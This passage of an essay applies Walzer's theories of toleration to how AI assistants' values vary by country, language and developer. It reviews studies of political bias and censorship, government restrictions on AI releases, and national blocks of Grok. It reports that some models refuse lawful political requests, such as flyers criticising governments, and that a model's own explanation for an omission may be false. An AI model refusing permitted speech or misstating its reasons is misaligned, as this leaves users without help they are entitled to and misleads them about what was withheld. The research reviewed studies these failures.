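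Adaptation can also exaggerate differences between countries. About 31% of both Americans and Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. Durmus and colleagues' model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default, but 73.9% when asked how a Russian would respond. An assistant that adapted to Russian users in this way would be offering them a stereotype. By contrast, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that the models it tested understate how much societies differ. It compared them with 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated how appropriate everyday behaviors are in various situations. The human samples were not representative, however, since on average 70% of the respondents were students.

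Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three local models: Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. None predicted opinion in its home countries as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini. The local models were much smaller, so this is not a fair test of what a well-funded one could achieve.

Less evidence exists on how answers change when a service detects the user's country. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, put a country into the system prompt and then made requests unrelated to place, such as one for a metaphor about time. Without a location, the models almost never mentioned the country. With one, the rate ranged from 3.8% of answers for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 21.6% for Llama 3.1-8B. The prompt also told the models to avoid being generic, which may have encouraged local references, and mentioning a local place is not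 a change in values. But the experiment does show that a location the user never typed can affect an unrelated answer.

According to Ynet's *Ask ChatGPT about Israel*, a firm called Whitebox sent ChatGPT the same questions about Israel from Israel, the United States, Turkey and Spain. The answers were broadly similar but differed in tone and framing. This is weak evidence because a commercial firm did the study and language varied along with location.

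It is not settled whether language or country affects assistants' answers more. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 test of fifteen models in 33 languages, in which language changed scores on a political questionnaire more than an assigned nationality did. Wedgwood and colleagues found the reverse with different questions and prompts.

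### The developer's country

Amayuelas and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered little, but their method would miss some differences because it compared each model's neutral passages with arguments the same model had written. For example, if a model's arguments for and against democracy both stayed within official limits, its neutral text could still fall exactly halfway between them.

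Studies that compare models directly find larger differences. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked models from several regions to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and analysed the moral judgments in the descriptions. The judgments differed by developer's region and, within the same model, by language. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, so a developer's country is only a rough guide to a model's judgments.

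Answers differ most on questions that a government wants people to avoid. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. Refusals were more common in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American developers.

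Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong. Not every such error is censorship, since the American models also gave completely wrong answers, though at a lower rate of 6% to 10%.

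Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more controlled experiment. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. They were also less likely to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the activity would support the government.

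When Liu and colleagues repeated the requests in Chinese, the Chinese models shifted from refusing outright towards deflecting, so counting refusals alone would miss part of the variation. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that refusals don't always follow the developer's language. Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more in Chinese. Some of those refusals occurred only because the model did not recognise the politician.

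American models also seem to apply one country's speech restrictions to users in another. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, queried ten models from an Australian internet address for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The models, developed by five companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and poems about governments that permit criticism and 34% of those about governments that restrict it. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarch, which does not apply to a protester in Brisbane.

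Some models refused to write a flyer about one leader, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or Charles III. OpenAI promises to tell users when it has omitted something and why, but that explanation may be false if the model composes it.

### The objection from unstable answers

The main objection to much of this research is that small changes of wording can change a model's answers more than culture does. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan (2025) identifies three assumptions behind survey-based tests: that a model's cultural leaning is stable and not produced by the test itself, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. In testing, Khan found significant problems with this approach. *On the Credibility of Evaluating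 LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes similar evidence from the World Values Survey, where rephrasing questions and answers significantly affected several models.

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, noise from the test itself exceeded the differences between models in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. Amayuelas and colleagues found that 88% of the variation in their neutral passages came from differences among the ten prompts for the same model, language and topic. Removing the randomness from the models' output did not change this.

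To address this, they averaged over the ten prompts. When they split the data in half, the two halves agreed closely on the overall pattern of languages and topics (0.93) but poorly on any single combination of model, language and topic (0.40). They also found that replacing one word with a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163, while changing the language moved it by 0.284 and changing the model by only 0.085. This suggests that the language effect is real but not much larger than that of a synonym. They had only one translation of each phrase, so some of the language effect may come from the translations.

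Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, tested whether models analyse the same violation of international law differently when the two countries involved swap roles. As a control, they reworded only the opening sentence of a prompt to measure how much the scores changed with wording alone. Swapping the countries changed the scores more. Waight and colleagues avoided multiple choice, had people compare open-ended answers, and repeated the test with questions that real users had asked. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* proposes a reliability check to run before interpreting a score as cultural.

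The objection is strongest against small effects in surveys. Wedgwood and colleagues used a single phrasing of "I am from X" in each language, so an average change of 0.007 could easily be due to that particular phrasing. Their larger results for predictions are probably safer. The objection is much weaker against the 75.3% result on China and against experiments that change only a place name.

### What the measurements reveal about intentions

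All of these tests observe a model's output, which often looks the same whether a slant comes from the training text, the people who rated answers, a written rule or a filter.

Waight and colleagues provide the best evidence for one of these causes. In an open dataset of Chinese web text, of the kind developers use to train models, they found 3.1 million documents that closely matched news the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from such news, so they had probably seen it in training. When the researchers trained a small open model on 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China than the original model did nearly 80% of the time.

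The researchers cannot inspect the training data of ChatGPT or Claude, so the last step remains an inference. But it plausibly explains how American assistants could favour the Chinese government when answering in Chinese, even though nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted this. The researchers have no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence the models.

The case for deliberate restriction is stronger for Chinese developers, though part of the evidence comes from Chinese rules that require companies to restrict political content, not from the models themselves. Pan and Xu found that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed on less sensitive topics, and that a version of ChatGLM released before those rules took effect in August 2023 refused far less than later Chinese models. They warn, however, that their study does not establish a causal link. Liu and colleagues'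 experiment shows that general caution cannot be the whole explanation, because a merely cautious model would treat Beijing and Washington alike, but it cannot identify which stage of development produced the difference. The Oversight Board also could not determine why the models it tested protected restrictive governments.

However, once a gap between languages is well documented, a developer can no longer say that it did not know. Waight and colleagues think companies could remove the gap, for instance by translating questions behind the scenes or by further training, although the state's influence on the underlying text might remain. A developer that leaves the gap in place does not necessarily want it, since it may have found the repair too expensive or harmful to other abilities.

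## Multinational empires, where a distant centre rules self-governing communities

In an empire, each community rules itself in matters such as worship, schooling and marriage, while imperial officials regulate the dealings between communities under a common code. In Rome, this code was the *jus gentium*, a body of law for cases involving foreigners. Officials cared most about the places where the groups met. According to Walzer, they did not allow strange commercial customs in the common markets, but they left family law to religious authorities or male elders.

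Peace between the communities depends on their being equally weak and able to appeal to the centre, as Greeks and Turks were under the Ottomans. Walzer thinks imperial power promotes toleration best when it is "distant, neutral, and overwhelming." A distant official has no stake in a quarrel over a temple wall, and a neutral one doesn't lend soldiers to either side. If the official also has far more soldiers than anyone else, neither side gains by starting a fight.

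Walzer argues that settled empires were tolerant because they were autocratic, so officials were not bound by the interests or prejudices of any group they had conquered. He thinks Roman proconsuls in Egypt and British regents in India probably ruled more evenhandedly than a local prince would have, or than local majorities do today.

He also partly defends imperial officials against the charge of "divide and rule." He grants that this was sometimes their policy, but argues that they did not create the divisions they exploited and that their subjects may have wanted to live apart. Many historians of British India would object that censuses and separate personal laws hardened divisions that had been looser. If they are right, a ruler who recognises groups in order to leave them alone may also help to fix who belongs to which group.

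When empires end, they also leave some groups exposed. Local minorities benefit most from a distant protector and tend to be its most loyal supporters, so the leaders of a new nation may treat them as collaborators. Walzer gives the example of Uganda, which forced out its Indian merchants and craftsmen shortly after British rule ended.

### Alexandria and the millets

Ancient Alexandria was roughly one-third Greek, one-third Jewish and one-third Egyptian. Under the Ptolemies, the dynasty that ruled Egypt before Rome, the three communities seem to have lived together in remarkable peace. They kept separate laws and social lives but traded goods and ideas. Walzer thinks the Greek-influenced Judaism of writers such as the philosopher Philo is unimaginable outside this setting.

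The peace weakened under Rome. Roman officials sometimes favoured the Greeks, who were the only formal citizens, and periods of bloody conflict followed. Later, messianic movements among the city's Jews, partly a response to Roman hostility, ended the coexistence. After anti-Jewish riots in 38 CE, Philo led a delegation to appeal to the centre, but by his account the emperor Caligula mocked the delegates and sent them away.

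Walzer suggests that the favouritism may have come from cultural affinity between Romans and Greeks, or from the Greeks' better political organisation. The second explanation requires no prejudice, because officials who try to be neutral may still hear more from the group that is better at petitioning them.

The contrast between the two periods is probably less sharp than Walzer's short account suggests. The Ptolemies were a Greek-speaking Macedonian dynasty, so they too were closer to the Greeks than to the Jews or Egyptians. Alexandria therefore supports the modest claim that rulers with a culture of their own can still keep the peace, but that trouble starts when they let one community use its closeness to them against the others.

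The Ottoman Empire developed a longer-lasting, religious form of the same regime. Islam was the established religion, but the Greek Orthodox, Armenian Orthodox and Jewish communities each formed a self-governing *millet*. The three were equal to one another whatever their size, and all faced the same restrictions in relation to Muslims, for example on dress, intermarriage and seeking converts. Everyone had to belong to some community, and members of a millet had no right of conscience against it. The Ottomans made some allowance at the margins, as when they gave the Karaites, a Jewish sect, fiscal independence in the sixteenth century, but this too was a concession to a group rather than to individuals.

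### One developer and many communities

Walzer does not discuss software, but a single AI developer could act like the centre of a multinational empire. It would train the model and write a short code that binds everyone, while communities would set the rest of the value policy for their own members. A Catholic school network, a Gulf education ministry and a secular broadcaster might all use the same model but decide for themselves how their assistants handle blasphemy, divorce or evolution. The developer's staff would step in only when someone broke the common code.

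OpenAI's localization policy already has roughly this form when a government or another operator provides the service, because the operator must follow the red lines but not the consumer promises. Several of the red lines also serve the purpose of an imperial code, because they would stop one community from using its assistant to harm another. But the arrangement would lack a way to appeal. If a ministry's AI tutor taught contempt for a neighbouring people, those neighbours would be neither the tutor's users nor OpenAI's customers, so they would need someone at the company who was willing to hear their complaint.

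Alexandria suggests testing whether such a developer applies the code in the same way to every community. If it lets one government's history tutor omit a massacre but refuses the same request from a smaller neighbour, it has taken sides, even if the written rules are identical. A large customer with a permanent office near the developer's headquarters could easily get better treatment than a minority church that has to use a feedback form. A developer also doesn't start out equally distant from every community, since its models' default answers tend to be closest to opinion in Western countries.

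The likeness is strong in two other ways. Users have no vote on the code, much as an emperor's subjects had none. The centre can also withdraw autonomy whenever it likes, because a local version depends on a contract and on a model that somebody else controls. If the developer retires the model, raises the price or tightens the rules, the community may have little choice but to adapt. The people who relied most on the centre would lose most, as in Uganda. A national government can pay for a replacement, whereas speakers of a small language may have only one good assistant.

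The comparison fails in other respects. No developer conquered its customers, and people can stop paying for a subscription, unlike a tax. Some communities can run a downloadable model on their own computers, and the developer cannot later take it back. A ministry can also choose between American and Chinese developers, while a village in Roman Egypt could not choose to be ruled from Persia. An assistant's rules cover much less of life than those of an empire, which decided who could hold land or command troops, or a millet, which decided whom its members could marry. But the assistant's rules matter more as schools and public offices come to depend on it.

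This makes "empire" a poor description of the developer's whole relationship with its users, though it better describes the part in which a central body that communities did not choose and cannot remove limits the rules they otherwise write themselves. The freedom to leave also belongs mainly to whoever signs the contract, such as a ministry that adopts an assistant for pupils who have not agreed to it.

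### Whether the centre is the company or the state behind it

A developer is itself subject to a government, which can decide who may use the developer's models, as the American government did twice in June 2026.

On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the order concerned a "jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safeguards, and argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It accepted that the government should be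 able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in statute.

Access returned in stages. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos. Users worldwide got Fable back on July 1. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions.

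The government treated OpenAI more gently. It asked the company to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI confirmed the request in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and complied, but objected to making this process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and "global partners who need them." The limits ended in July, when a White House official disputed that OpenAI had ever needed permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official may be legally correct, but two weeks earlier OpenAI had watched a competitor lose its best products overnight, so it probably did not feel entirely free to refuse.

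The same government also promotes American models abroad. Its American SI Exports Program ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI) carries out a 2025 executive order that, according to the law firm Baker Botts, aims to advance American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from foreign adversaries. In November 2026, the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies whose packages American diplomats will offer to foreign buyers from a "menu" (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Applicants had to explain how their proposals advance American national interests, according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off push to sell AI abroad* (2026).

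OpenAI is an anchor partner of the programme, which supports OpenAI for Chile, a partnership that OpenAI announced on November 17. The partnership does not look much like conquest. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) describes a non-binding memorandum that commits nobody to invest or buy anything. Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026) quotes Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, welcoming it with some pride: "We are the first Latin American country to establish this direct collaboration" (translated from Spanish).

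Some critics think Washington makes too little use of the programme as an instrument of power. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration must treat the programme as economic statecraft, not as a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If they are right about how it works now, the programme is closer to ordinary trade promotion than to imperial policy.

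The centre seems to be the company on some questions and the state on others. OpenAI and Anthropic write the code that governs what their assistants will say, and none of the conditions reported in June concerned answers about religion, sex or politics. Lutnick did write that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove notes, but the context was security. The government's power is over availability, so Washington can decide whether a ministry in Santiago has a model at all, while the developer decides which local rules the ministry may write for it.

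The company is not simply the government's agent. Bove also recalls that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Defense Department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A developer that can resist its government gives foreign users some protection, though the events of June showed that this protection has limits.

The government's role makes it much harder to keep an equal distance from all users. A developer can try to treat Chileans and Americans alike, but the American government has no duty to do so. In June it divided users by nationality and restored Mythos first to organisations based in the United States. It may have had good security reasons. But from abroad this resembles Roman Alexandria more than Ptolemaic Alexandria, because one group of users has a special relationship with the people in charge. According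 to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and took it as a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

### Internal minorities

A perfectly neutral centre would protect communities from one another, but it would still do little for internal minorities, meaning people who dissent within a tolerated group or hold a subordinate place in it.

British rule in India is a severe example. For many years the East India Company, and then the British government, tolerated sati, the practice in which a Hindu widow burned to death on her husband's funeral pyre, because of a declared intention to respect Hindu and Muslim beliefs. The British banned it only in 1829, with what Walzer calls "extraordinary reluctance." He points out that the widow was often coerced, so a modern state would have to treat the act as murder.

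Hindus disagreed about sati. The Bengali reformer Rammohan Roy campaigned against it, while others petitioned the British to keep it legal. The officials thought they were respecting Hindu belief by leaving the matter to the community, but in practice they left it to whoever had the most authority there, and that was rarely the widow.

Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, turned this kind of case into a general objection in her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* She argued that many cultures are largely concerned with controlling women, above all in marriage, sex and the home. Giving such a group the right to run its own affairs therefore tends to strengthen the men already in charge. Much of this control is private, so an outsider who looks only at a group's formal rules will miss it. She wanted women, especially younger women, to take part in any negotiation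 over group rights.

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, whose *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) Okin criticised, distinguishes two kinds of claim that groups make. An *external protection* shields a group from decisions made by the larger society, for example by guaranteeing schools in its language. An *internal restriction* limits what the group's own members may do, for example by punishing them for leaving its religion. Kymlicka thinks liberals can accept many external protections but should reject internal restrictions that violate members' basic liberties. The millets fail this standard because, although they protected Jews and Christians from being absorbed by a Muslim majority, they gave them no freedom to dissent from their own leaders.

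Applied to assistants, the distinction sorts some requests quite well. Suppose a small religious community asks a developer for three things:

- The developer should train the model on the community's own texts, so that it stops describing their rituals through the eyes of outsiders. This is an external protection, and it costs members nothing.
- The community's version should not tell members how to get a civil divorce. This is an internal restriction, because it keeps people from learning about rights they have.
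- The assistant should report members who ask about leaving the faith. This is a much worse internal restriction, and it could amount to persecution under OpenAI's red lines.

Okin's objection still applies to requests that look harmless. A tutor that teaches in the community's language and from its own tradition sounds like an external protection, but it also limits what girls can find out if their families allow them no other source of information. The developer cannot tell from the wording of the rules whether this is happening. It would need to know who uses the tutor and what other sources they have, and it would have to ask people other than the leaders who signed the contract.

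A developer has one advantage over the British in India, because it can withhold its help without forcing anyone to do anything. Kymlicka is cautious about letting a liberal state force its principles on a national minority, even an illiberal one, because force resembles colonial rule. Refusing to build a reporting tool is therefore easier to justify than a ban. But refusal may achieve less, since the community can go to a less scrupulous developer, and its dissenters would then be worse off than under a compromise.

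### Exit and the global version

One reply is that groups may set strict rules as long as their members can leave. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends a strong version of this view, in which the freedom to leave is an individual's main protection against a group. Empires offered something like this freedom. Walzer describes heretics, "cultural vagabonds" and intermarried couples who fled to capitals such as Rome, Baghdad or Vienna, which became fairly liberal and were the only places where social space was arranged to fit individuals rather than groups.

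But many potential dissidents could not afford to move or had families to look after. In a 2002 essay on exit, Okin argued that such obstacles fall hardest on women. Girls in strict communities often get less schooling and marry early, and they may have learned to see any other life as unthinkable, so the people with the most reason to leave may be the least able to.

The global version of an assistant, the ordinary consumer product without a community's rules, could serve as a kind of capital. It is better than Vienna was for finding information, because a young woman with a phone can ask about divorce law at midnight without giving up her family or job, then return to the community's version the next morning. She can escape the community's rules without leaving the community, whereas in an empire escaping the rules meant leaving.

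In most other ways, an assistant does much less than the imperial capital did. The capital offered work, lodging, other dissidents and some safety from one's relatives. An assistant can give a woman the address of a shelter, but it can't house her. It also helps only someone who can reach it privately, and a husband who checks her phone or a state that blocks the service can prevent that. Even where the service isn't blocked, the events of June 2026 showed that people everywhere can lose a global version overnight because of a decision made in Washington.

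Easy access to a global version could also change how communities behave, though nobody yet knows in which direction. When dissidents moved to the capital, the communities they left lost their critics and could remain closed. Dissenters who read outside sources and stay at home may instead argue for change from within. Leaders who fear this have a reason to demand that schools and families block the global version. A developer that justifies strict local rules by saying users can switch to the global version would then have to refuse, because the justification fails if people can't switch when they need to.

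### A uniform minimum with local variation above it

The imperial regime supports a value policy that applies a short list of rules everywhere and gives communities wide freedom to vary the rest. A user gets the rules of the school, church or country that provides the assistant, and has no separate claim to rules of her own.

A developer that copied the imperial model faithfully would have very few rules that applied to every community. Imperial officials wanted taxes and peace, and rules that served only those aims allowed sati for decades. The equivalent for AI would forbid communities to attack or spy on one another but would let each do almost anything to its own members. To protect internal minorities, a developer would have to add rules that empires mostly lacked. It could bar assistants from reporting users to community leaders, require every local version to disclose that it omits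 some topics, and keep emergency information available to everyone. It could also refuse contracts that require blocking the global version.

These additions seem worth making, but each new rule gives the developer's staff more say over how distant communities live, and an imperial code secured fairness only as the centre understood it. A religious leader could reasonably object that a duty to disclose omissions already reflects a liberal belief that people should choose among sources. The best defence is that such rules mostly preserve a member's ability to question the others, and do not tell her what to conclude. That defence works for disclosure and emergency help, but it would not justify a uniform answer on whether divorce is wrong.

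It also leaves one company, under one government, with the authority to write the minimum. Walzer opposes a single centre of power for the whole world, so he would not accept this arrangement just because the rules were good.

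## International society, where each state decides within its borders

When an empire breaks up, the communities it ruled usually want states of their own. Walzer thinks most groups with a territory would rather have a government, an army and a border than somebody else's protection, because political independence is a much stronger form of the self-rule that empires allowed. Once a group is independent, other states leave its laws, religion and family customs alone. Walzer calls international society the most tolerant of all societies, though it was hard to join until recently.

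### Sovereignty as a form of toleration

States leave one another alone for various reasons. People in one country may be curious about another country's customs, or indifferent to them. They may accept a bargain in which neither country worries about the other's practices. Or they may hate those practices but be unwilling to raise an army and cross the border to stop them. Walzer counts all of these as toleration, and remarks that "live and let live" is a fairly easy maxim to follow when a clear line separates the people involved.

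Toleration is harder for diplomats, who have to negotiate with tyrants and murderers and accommodate countries whose dominant culture condones slavery, torture or the oppression of women. Walzer thinks a diplomat who shakes a tyrant's hand is, in effect, wearing gloves, so the handshake has no moral significance. But the bargain does, because in making it the diplomat recognises the other country as an independent state. She may do this for the sake of peace, or because she believes people have to reform their own culture or religion.

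International society's toleration ends at acts that "shock the conscience of humankind," a limit that comes from the legal doctrine of humanitarian intervention. Walzer gave massacre and enslavement as examples of such acts in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Intervention is voluntary, and international society has no police force of its own.

The Khmer Rouge regime in Cambodia crossed this limit, and Vietnam invaded and overthrew it. Vietnam also had its own reasons to invade, since the Khmer Rouge had been attacking its border villages. Walzer regards this as a lucky and uncommon coincidence, because moral horror alone rarely outweighs the risks of war. States can also impose sanctions, as some did against apartheid South Africa, but he thinks these rarely work.

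International society therefore tolerates a great deal on principle, and more because it is weak. The distinction matters to reformers, though perhaps not to the victims of a massacre, because only toleration out of weakness is a failure by the society's own standards.

### The UAE's version of ChatGPT

If this regime were extended to AI assistants, each government would decide how they behave on its territory, and developers would accept that decision unless the government demanded something extreme. Walzer does not extend the regime to software himself. The United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies that does not allow political parties, is probably the best test so far.

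The UAE was the first partner in OpenAI for Countries, a programme that OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes as "rooted in democratic values." The agreement covered a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, and the partners included G42, an AI group chaired by a brother of the UAE's president. OpenAI had already made the kind of bargain that Walzer's diplomats make, with a government that doesn't share the values OpenAI professes.

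On February 6, 2026, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported for the news site Semafor that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE. OpenAI would not retrain its model from the beginning, which would cost too much, but would give an existing model further training. The global version would stay available alongside it. The evidence for the various parts of this story differs a good deal:

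| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The adapted version is meant for the UAE government's use | OpenAI officials, speaking to Semafor |
| It will accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| The UAE hopes it will follow the monarchy's political line | One unnamed person who worked on the project |
| The global version will follow Emirati law and tell users when a restriction applies | Semafor's account of OpenAI's plans, which fits the company's published policy |
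| A user who asks about gay rights may learn that the request breaks the law | A hypothetical example about some future country |

OpenAI published its statement on localization the same day, without mentioning the UAE.

"For the government's use" could mean that officials use the assistant to draft letters or that ministries offer it to the public. The political line would matter far more in the second case, because few residents will read answers written for officials. Ministries that offered it to the public would also become the operator, and OpenAI's promise to keep the balance of facts unchanged would not bind them.

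Since February, the cooperation has grown, mostly in less political areas. In August, OpenAI began letting business customers run a model on computers inside the UAE. According to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*, this option supported only GPT-5.2 and lacked several features, including image generation. OpenAI also said its UAE user base had tripled in a year. The global version therefore probably matters more to most residents than anything built for officials.

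On November 2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Abu Dhabi for the signing of four agreements. Under one, the emirate is turning some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that the systems can help officials check permit applications. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that a pilot on food imports was already running and that officials keep the final decision. Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, says the aim is to cut the work from days to minutes. Two others concern the state oil company and a sovereign investment fund. The fourth is a five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary to promote AI in government, business and education.

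The state news agency's account, in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), does not mention an adapted ChatGPT. OpenAI may have finished it for internal use, absorbed it into the five-year agreement or dropped it. Nothing in the November announcements suggests a political slant, and there is little reason for one in checking food imports. The education part deserves more attention because a government has far more reason to care about the wording of a history lesson.

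### Blocking a foreign assistant

A government can also block an assistant whose behavior it dislikes. Several have blocked Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X.

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. Indonesia was the first country to act directly against the service, blocking it on January 10, 2026, according to *Grok* (Trajano, 2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school. Malaysia followed within a day, and the Philippines announced a ban on January 15.

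The governments gave fairly specific reasons. Michigan Public (2026) reports that an Indonesian official, Alexander Sabar, said Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornography made from photographs of real residents. Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI demanding stronger protection. Trajano writes that the existing safeguards relied largely on users reporting images after the fact.

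All three countries had restored access by early February, according to Business Today's *Indonesia restores access to Elon Musk's Grok under conditional approval* (2026). Indonesia did so after X committed to complying better with local rules, according to Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. Sabar warned that the ministry would suspend the service again if it found further violations.

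Turkey had acted earlier and for a different reason. The Star's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that an Ankara court blocked some of Grok's content on July 9, 2025, after the authorities said it had insulted President Erdogan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. The order covered about 50 posts, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). In September, another court order targeted Grok's whole X account, citing national security and public order. Turkey had not yet enforced it when IntelliNews published *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account*.

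Italy and South Korea both restricted the Chinese assistant DeepSeek over privacy. Italy's data protection authority ordered a block in January 2025, after the company told it that European law did not apply to its service. South Korea suspended new downloads the next month and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

Almost every government condemns sexual images of real children, while far fewer would punish an insult to a president. International society leaves both decisions to each state. Outsiders may criticise Turkey's law against insulting its president, but they have no authority to overrule it, and X has to obey, fight in a Turkish court or leave.

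Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines gave consent and children's safety as their reasons for blocking Grok, and a secular government could have given the same ones. Indonesia and Malaysia have Muslim majorities and the Philippines is mostly Catholic, but Trajano rejects religious conservatism as the explanation because other conservative societies with similar problems did not block Grok. She thinks these three could act quickly because they had blocked pornography and gambling sites before, though that explains their speed better than their motives.

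A temporary block seems to work best as a bargaining tool. It burdens a state less than most other measures against a foreign power, and a large market makes the threat credible. Trajano also sees drawbacks, since users may get round the block or move to less regulated services, and people in countries with weak safeguards stay unprotected.

The European Union, a much larger market, shows that size alone does not bring quick enforcement. Vergnolle thinks a law the EU already had should have helped prevent the Grok scandal, but in December 2026 she still saw the European Commission's investigation as a test of whether regulators could enforce that law at all.

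### The precedent from social media

Social media companies developed a milder tool than a block, which hides particular posts in one country while leaving them visible elsewhere. Twitter, now X, announced that it would do this in 2012 and first used the tool against a neo-Nazi group in Germany. Albergotti notes that Facebook, Google and Apple have also long censored material to operate in some countries. In July 2025, the Turkish court similarly treated Grok as an account whose offending posts it could list.

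The method works poorly for an assistant, which writes each answer when someone asks. A court can order the removal of 50 existing posts, but it cannot list the answers that an assistant has not yet given. The developer has to anticipate them, but the same question can produce different answers, and some users will find ways around the restrictions.

Albergotti concludes that governments will find AI much harder to control than social media, partly because people can run open models on their own devices. This is plausible for a determined dissident, but ordinary users may be worse off than they are with social media. When one country hides a post, people abroad can still see it and tell others. If an assistant answers more blandly in one country, there is no missing item for anyone to notice, so users depend much more on the developer to tell them about the change.

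### Red lines and the humanitarian limit

A developer's red lines resemble Walzer's humanitarian limit, because both mark the point at which respect for local decisions ends. They differ in almost everything else. OpenAI's are the example here:

| | Humanitarian limit | OpenAI's red lines |
|---|---|---|
| What they forbid | Acts such as massacre and enslavement | Using its models for severe harms, including persecution and mass surveillance, and for manipulation or eroding civic participation |
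| Who may enforce them | Any state | OpenAI, over its own models |
| Who must enforce them | Nobody | OpenAI, by its own promise |
| How | Force, sanctions or condemnation | Refusing a request or withdrawing the service |

AI developers' red lines are much stricter than the threshold for invading a country. Rigging an election without killing anyone would not justify an invasion, but a government that used OpenAI's models to do it would cross the company's line. This makes sense because a state's best excuse for tolerating atrocities next door is the harm a war would do, and a company doesn't have that excuse when it can refuse to help without killing anyone.

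Walzer observes that states usually intervene only when they also have a self-interested reason to, but a developer's self-interest will often favour keeping the customer. MGX, an investment firm that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti wrote in February that Abu Dhabi might again be crucial as Altman sought another $50 billion. This is not evidence that OpenAI has softened a rule for the UAE.

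Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a developer had enforced its red lines. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges that some of its public commitments, on the company's intentions in training and its limits on deployment, go beyond directly measurable behaviour. A ministry's private service might cross a red line without outside researchers seeing it. Developers, too, will therefore probably tolerate more than their principles allow.

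### Whether a government speaks for its people

A developer that defers to a country's government may be deferring to people whom most of the country would like to remove. Walzer answered a similar criticism of his views on war in "The Moral Standing of States" (1980). He argued that a state is legitimate if its government fits the political life of its people, and that foreigners must normally presume that it does.

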